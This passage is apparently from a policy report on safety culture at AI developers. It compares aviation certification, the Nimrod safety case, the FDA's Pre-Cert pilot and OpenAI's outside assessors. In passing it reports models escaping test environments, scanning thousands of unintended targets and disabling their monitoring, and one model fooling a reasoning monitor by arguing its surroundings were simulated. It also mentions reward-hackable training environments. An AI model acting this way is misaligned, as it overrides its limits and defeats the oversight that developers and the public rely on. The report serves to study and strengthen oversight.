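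An outside tester caught in three days the sort of behaviour that went unnoticed for months in Irregular's environments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Irregular, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only days earlier, so testers everywhere had reason to be alert. Even so, monitoring seems to have mattered more than who employed the testers. The Hugging Face attack also supports this, because the models got out through an unknown security flaw, which a clearer agreement between two companies would not have closed.

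Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, attributes the breaches to a failure of supplier management rather than to four developers losing control of four models. Anthropic first took a similar view but revised it in a second assessment. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the breaches, but after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that its models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. In a simulated exercise of the same kind, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

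A shared tester has advantages. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its own incident two days later. A firm that tests models from four developers also sees more failures than any one of them, so it could collect experience from across the industry.

Confidentiality limits what other developers learn from a contractor's incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular had informed Google by the end of July, but Google thought it didn't need to tell the public because its model had done no damage. The delay probably did other developers little harm, because Anthropic had already published the main lesson. But if all four clients had reasoned as Google did, nobody else would have heard of the problem.

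Anthropic has since set rules for outside testers based on this experience. They should verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since one model that couldn't reach its intended target had scanned about 9,000 others. Prompts should tell the model to stay off the internet, rather than that there is no internet, because an instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network.

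### Code that no employee wrote

When a contractor does the work, its engineers at least learn from it, but when an AI model writes the code, possibly nobody does. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that, by its own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not show how carefully anyone read that code.

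In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026), a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the reasons for a design are mostly in people's heads. The code records what the designers decided, but usually not which alternatives they rejected or what would have to change for the decision to become wrong. AI models learn from written records, so she says they pick up very little of this knowledge. She mentions several papers from a 2026 conference in which researchers used AI to work out the architecture of existing programs. The tools were good at identifying modules and their connections, but largely failed to recover the ideas behind them.

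Shaw also describes a chemical plant that had just moved its operators into a central control room. They used to notice new smells or changes in sound while walking around the plant, which the control room's instruments didn't show. Her paper is a keynote address, so the examples illustrate her argument without testing it. The examples are also about what the tools lack, whereas the worry about AI developers is that their engineers will lose knowledge they now have, or never gain it.

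That worry assumes that people come to understand a program largely by making decisions about it and repairing it. An engineer who writes the rule for choosing between two fuel computers has to decide what happens if the chosen one can't transmit, while a reviewer who reads the finished rule may find it sensible and never think of that question. If a model wrote the rule, there may be no colleague who can explain why it works as it does.

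Newcomers may be affected most. SignalFire writes that graduates used to spend their first 12 to 18 months on simple code, tests and routine debugging under a mentor, and that large technology companies have automated those tasks with AI. Entry-level hiring at 12 such companies is about 65% below its 2019 level. AI can't be the only reason, because hiring of all kinds fell sharply in 2023. These figures don't cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

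### Review and testing as a substitute

Compilers, which translate a programming language into instructions for the processor, took over work that programmers once did by hand, and people could still judge the resulting software. DO-178B already expects people who did not write a program to review and test it. AI-written code might make software safer if engineers spent the time it saved on requirements, because errors in requirements cause nearly all the known failures of flight software.

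The comparison with compilers is imperfect because an AI model starts from a request in ordinary language and has to fill in whatever the request leaves out, so its reviewer has to judge choices that a compiler doesn't make. Even for compilers, which follow fixed rules and should preserve the program's meaning, DO-178B requires extra checks at Level A if they add instructions that don't trace back to the source code.

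More code also takes more time to review. Suppose a team produces 1,000 lines a week and spends ten hours reviewing them, or 36 seconds a line. If AI raises its output to 5,000 lines, the team must either spend 50 hours on review or cut review to about seven seconds a line. SignalFire reports that the bottleneck at technology companies has already moved from writing code to reviewing it.

Review came under such pressure at Anthropic, which by spring 2026 was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. These environments are the automatically scored tasks on which the company trains its models by reinforcement learning. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, and its checks flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings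 as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this material AI had written, so the episode is evidence about overloaded reviewers and not about lost skill.

Another AI model could review the code, but it might accept faulty reasoning too easily. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the summer's breaches. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5, because it too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened did better. An AI code reviewer would probably also be more useful if it tested what the program does instead of relying on the writer's explanation.

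### Experiments on skill

In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how using AI affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

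Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who let it write everything. But the researchers did not assign these habits at random, so the more curious programmers may have learned more regardless of how they used the assistant. The experiment also tested only one short session with unfamiliar material, so it can't show what happens to an engineer who directs AI agents for a year.

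The nearest evidence on people who already have a skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations *without* AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and wasn't an experiment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the decline. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from noticing a gap in a software requirement.

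Engineers may not notice if AI makes their work worse. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset. AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved enough that the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason not to rely on engineers' assurances that they understand code they didn't write.

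None of these studies measured whether people who have stopped writing code are more likely to miss dangerous faults when they review it. An AI developer could test this by planting known faults in code before review, including missing conditions as well as ordinary bugs, and comparing reviewers who still write some of the code with those who only direct AI. It would need to choose at random who keeps writing code, because people who volunteer may be better engineers, and to remove the planted faults afterwards.

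Anthropic has grown rapidly while shifting to AI-written code. If its research and engineering staff grew at the rate Zeki reports and left at the rate SignalFire reports, only about one in five of those working there in August 2026 had joined before February 2025, when people still wrote nearly all of the code. Many of the others had learned to program well elsewhere, but they would have learned Anthropic's own systems mostly through code that Claude had written.

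## Whether culture can be inspected, required or replaced by evidence about the product

When few of a company's engineers wrote its code themselves, outsiders have more reason to examine the code rather than trust the engineers. Similarly, in 2011 Rushby wanted aircraft regulators to look more at the software and less at how the company had produced it, because he was worried about outsourcing. Others have tried to inspect a company's culture directly or to require a good one.

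### Examining the product

Rushby proposed that certifiers rely more on tools that analyse requirements, specifications and code. A tool applies the same test to a newcomer's program as to an established supplier's, and engineers can rerun it after every change.

One such method is model checking, in which a tool checks every situation that a description of the system allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For example, if each of two fuel computers like those on the Airbus A340 could have any combination of ten faults (an invented number), the pair would have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. Reviewers might discuss a few dozen of these in a meeting, but a model checker can cover them all. If the rule is that some computer or backup must always be able to command the pumps, the model checker will find the case in which the healthier computer cannot transmit and the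 backups stay off.

Ordinary model checkers need concrete details that early requirements lack. Rushby recommended a newer kind that can reason about quantities without giving each one a fixed value. DO-178C lets companies count some mathematical analysis towards approval if it is *sound*, meaning it may raise false alarms but will not miss an error of the kind it is designed to detect. Approval then depends partly on trust in the tool rather than in the company, and many companies can share the tool and experts can examine it.

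Rushby also wanted a future version of DO-178 to explain why each objective is there and how the objectives together support the claim that the software is safe, an argument the present version leaves implicit. A company that wanted to replace MC/DC testing could then see everything the testing was supposed to achieve. Newcomers would also have a written record of some of what experienced engineers know.

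Someone still has to choose the rules and describe the world to the tool, however. If the engineer forgets that a computer can lose its ability to transmit, the model checker will find nothing wrong. Analysts could have checked whether MCAS met Boeing's internal requirement not to interfere with dive recovery when a sensor gave a false reading. But they would have had to enter a reaction time for the pilots. The design looks acceptable with the four seconds that Boeing assumed, but not with the ten or more that its test pilot needed. The analysis would have made the assumption easier to see, but a person would still have had to decide which figure was right.

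Rushby accepts that people have to think of the right properties and specify them correctly. His simple monitor, the kind that could have limited MCAS, reduces how much they have to get right, because it checks only a few safety rules. It also has a mathematical advantage, which is that roughly

rate of dangerous output ≤ rate of system failure × P(monitor imperfect)

A system that fails once in 100,000 hours, with a monitor that has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, would produce dangerous output at most once in 100 million hours. Engineers cannot usually multiply the failure rates of two programs like this, because both may fail in the same difficult situation. They can here because the second number is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and a perfect monitor never fails. The system must also have no way to interfere with the monitor, whereas OpenAI's agents were able to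 disable their monitoring.

AI models are harder to examine in this way because no written requirements fully determine what they do. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety or AI for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*. One pointed out that each round of training can create new hazards. Another doubted that it makes sense to certify a system whose behaviour evolves by design. A third suggested constraining the outputs to an expected range, which is close to Rushby's monitor. This approach works for an autopilot, where engineers can say which pitch angles are dangerous, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that can write and run its own programs.

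### The Nimrod safety case

An explicit safety argument is useful only if somebody reads it critically. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent review, concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot duct. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

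Military regulations had required a safety case for aircraft such as the Nimrod since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was among these hazards. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

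Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so long experience made them less careful. That experience was also weaker evidence than they thought, because the refuelling equipment was much newer than the aircraft and a rare hazard can stay hidden for decades.

Haddon-Cave wrote that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. He knew where the fire had started, so hindsight may have made the hazard look easier to find than it was. But anyone reading the safety case in 2004 could have counted the hazards it left open. This supports the use of explicit arguments, because the gaps were on paper for a careful reader to find. It also shows that such arguments can't replace a safety culture, because three organisations had reason to read the safety case and none read it properly.

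Haddon-Cave (2017) later described how the military's safety cases had led to "paper safety". He wanted to replace them with short "Risk Cases" that an organisation writes for itself, as an aid to thinking. People who know the aircraft would then do the thinking, though they may also be the ones already most convinced that it is safe. The review therefore also recommended more independence, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate its aircraft.

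One bad safety case doesn't show that most are bad. Despite its title, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* leaves open which research methods should be used to find out whether safety cases work.

### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

The FDA tried to inspect the organisation as well as the product. In 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that analyses heart rhythms. Companies change such software every few weeks or months, too often for a review process designed around hardware. The FDA wanted to assess each company first and give those that passed a shorter review of each product, or no review for the least risky ones.

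FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) lists five principles of excellence: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and proactive culture. Proactive culture meant "a proactive approach to surveillance, assessment of user needs, and continuous learning". The patient safety principle is closer than this to safety culture as defined here, because the company had to treat patient safety as critical in all its decisions.

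Companies could choose which part of the business the FDA would assess. This was reasonable because culture varies between departments, but a company could have put forward its best department. A merger or major reorganisation might trigger a new assessment. This rule seems sensible, since defects at Avaya increased after people left.

Nine companies took part in the FDA's precertification pilot. FDA staff met their software engineers, security specialists, clinical staff, customer service staff and personnel managers, and looked at the figures the companies used to run their work. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports 250 indicators and metrics, which the agency sorted into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, use of the device, repeat testing after changes, releases, withdrawn releases, services and security. These mostly measure how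 the software and its development are going, and none of the categories directly covers what happens to an engineer who asks for a delay.

The FDA also noticed that some companies made better use of their figures than others. At the first level, a company could show that it followed its written procedures. At the next, it monitored figures related to safety, and at the highest, it could point to changes it had made because of them. To reach the highest level, AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, would have had to show which of the hospitals' letters about burned patients had led it to change the machine, since filing them would not have been enough.

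In the pilot, the FDA learned more from evidence that a company's processes worked and kept working than from the written procedures. Reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company had passed or a detailed report, but a short summary raised more questions than it answered. The first assessments had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision about a product.

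The most important finding was that assessing the company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. A careful company can still build an app that misreads one kind of heartbeat. The agency was not yet ready even to name low-risk devices for which assessing the company would be enough.

Pre-Cert ended in September 2022 mainly for legal reasons. The FDA could not make companies provide information beyond what existing law required. It had also restricted the pilot to one approval route, which few of the companies' products used. Any special conditions it set for a product on that route would have applied to similar products from companies that had never joined. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and felt vindicated. The law also kept the number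 of companies small, since asking ten or more for the same information would have required separate approval.

Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a message to a system safety mailing list, complained that the final report was "free of any 'key findings'". That is too harsh, but he was right that the pilot did not answer its main question, whether companies with better assessments make safer software. Nine volunteer companies with few products were not enough to show this, and the law stopped the experiment from continuing.

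### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see | Limits |
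|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model at different stages, and records of its training, testing and monitoring | This run only; scope of a second study not agreed |
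| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which calls for independent assessments of the company's safety controls.

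Most of this is inspection of the product. METR can choose what to look for within its training run, so it may find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor would learn about culture mainly by talking to staff, which OpenAI has restricted.

Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read Slack, where staff message each other. She thinks talking to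 employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots".

Some invented numbers illustrate her point. Suppose that five of 500 employees know about an alert that their team ignored. If assessors interview 20 people at random, they have about an 18% chance of meeting one of the five. Now suppose instead that anyone may approach the assessors in private, and that each of the five has a 40% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one comes forward is

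1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

If the company has to be told first, and this reduces each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 23%. An assessor who asks only planned questions will also miss whatever nobody thought to ask about.

OpenAI has some good reasons to be cautious, because its staff know trade secrets and security details, and their casual remarks may be wrong. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, which prevents rumours from becoming findings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These publication rules already protect many of the company's secrets, which weakens the case for also restricting private conversations.

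OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Nobody has agreed on a standard, but METR had proposed one in October that called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than this proposal. Assessors in other fields have also interviewed staff, as the FAA's expert panel did at Boeing.

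Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers who left OpenAI in the autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a dispute with the company, but he was also its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

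Time is another constraint. The investigators of that attack had only six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six people working for four months should be able to read much more for themselves.

### Rules that demand a safety culture

A regulator could also require companies to have a safety culture, hoping that they will then build one. Such rules already exist for aircraft, cars and AI.

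The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, requires safety management systems, which are organised ways to find hazards, judge the risks, control them and check whether the controls work. The rules at first covered airlines and air traffic control and, as Hayes and Skogstad note, now also cover companies that design and build aircraft. The FAA adopted its own version for manufacturers in 2024, after Congress ordered it to in response to the 737 MAX crashes. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to implement it.

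The FAA's rule requires a code of ethics stating that "safety is the organization's highest priority", and a confidential system through which employees can report hazards "without concern of reprisal". A company that finds a hazard must also tell any other company it knows could deal with it. A manufacturer would clearly break the rule by having no reporting system or by punishing someone who used it. The duty to warn other companies is also fairly clear, and could help in cases like the faulty disagreement alert on the MAX. But a company could meet the requirement to have a code of ethics even if its managers ignored the code.

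ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars, requires organisations to "create, foster, and sustain a safety culture". An annex gives examples of good and poor cultures to help assessors. One sign of a poor culture is a reward system that favours cost and schedule over safety. Because these are only examples, a carmaker that pays bonuses for meeting deadlines has not automatically broken the standard. An assessor who thought the culture was poor would have to justify that judgement, and the carmaker could respond with evidence of training courses and posters. ISO 26262 is not a law, although customers often require it in contracts.

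The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for serious risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach". A breach of either commitment would be hard to prove. The code also lists more specific indicators, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and no retaliation against employees who take concerns to the authorities.

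Retaliation is the easiest of these to test, because a dismissed employee can bring evidence. Surveys are less reliable. Snorre A had favourable survey results before its blowout. Surveys could also make matters worse if managers let staff know which answers the company needs. Evidence that managers acted on reports would be better, but an outsider has to see the reports to judge it.

### One more document

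One objection to a written culture requirement is that companies will satisfy it with documents alone. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time on elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. It gives the military safety cases for the Nimrod aircraft as an example. A culture requirement could add to this problem by taking engineers' time away from making the system safe.

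The best answer is to regulate actions that a record or a witness can contradict, rather than attitudes. A rule might require the company to answer every safety concern in writing within 30 days and to let inspectors speak privately with any employee. An inspector could then choose 20 concerns at random and trace what happened to each. If the company had ignored a fifth of them, the chance of catching at least one would be

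1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The company could evade this check by discouraging people from filing concerns, so the inspector would also ask randomly chosen employees what concerns they had raised and compare their answers with the files. This is much harder to fake than a policy, and it follows the FDA's finding that processes in use are more informative than written procedures. The inspector would need free access to staff, which OpenAI's assessors don't have.

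Companies would still produce documents, but these would describe events that other people remember. A vague requirement may also have some value, if Norway's experience is a guide, because it gives the regulator a reason to discuss culture with companies. Neither kind of rule helps with a danger that nobody at the company has recognised. An engineer who doesn't know that fuel can reach a hot duct won't file a concern about it, so an inspector who traces every concern in the records won't find the danger.
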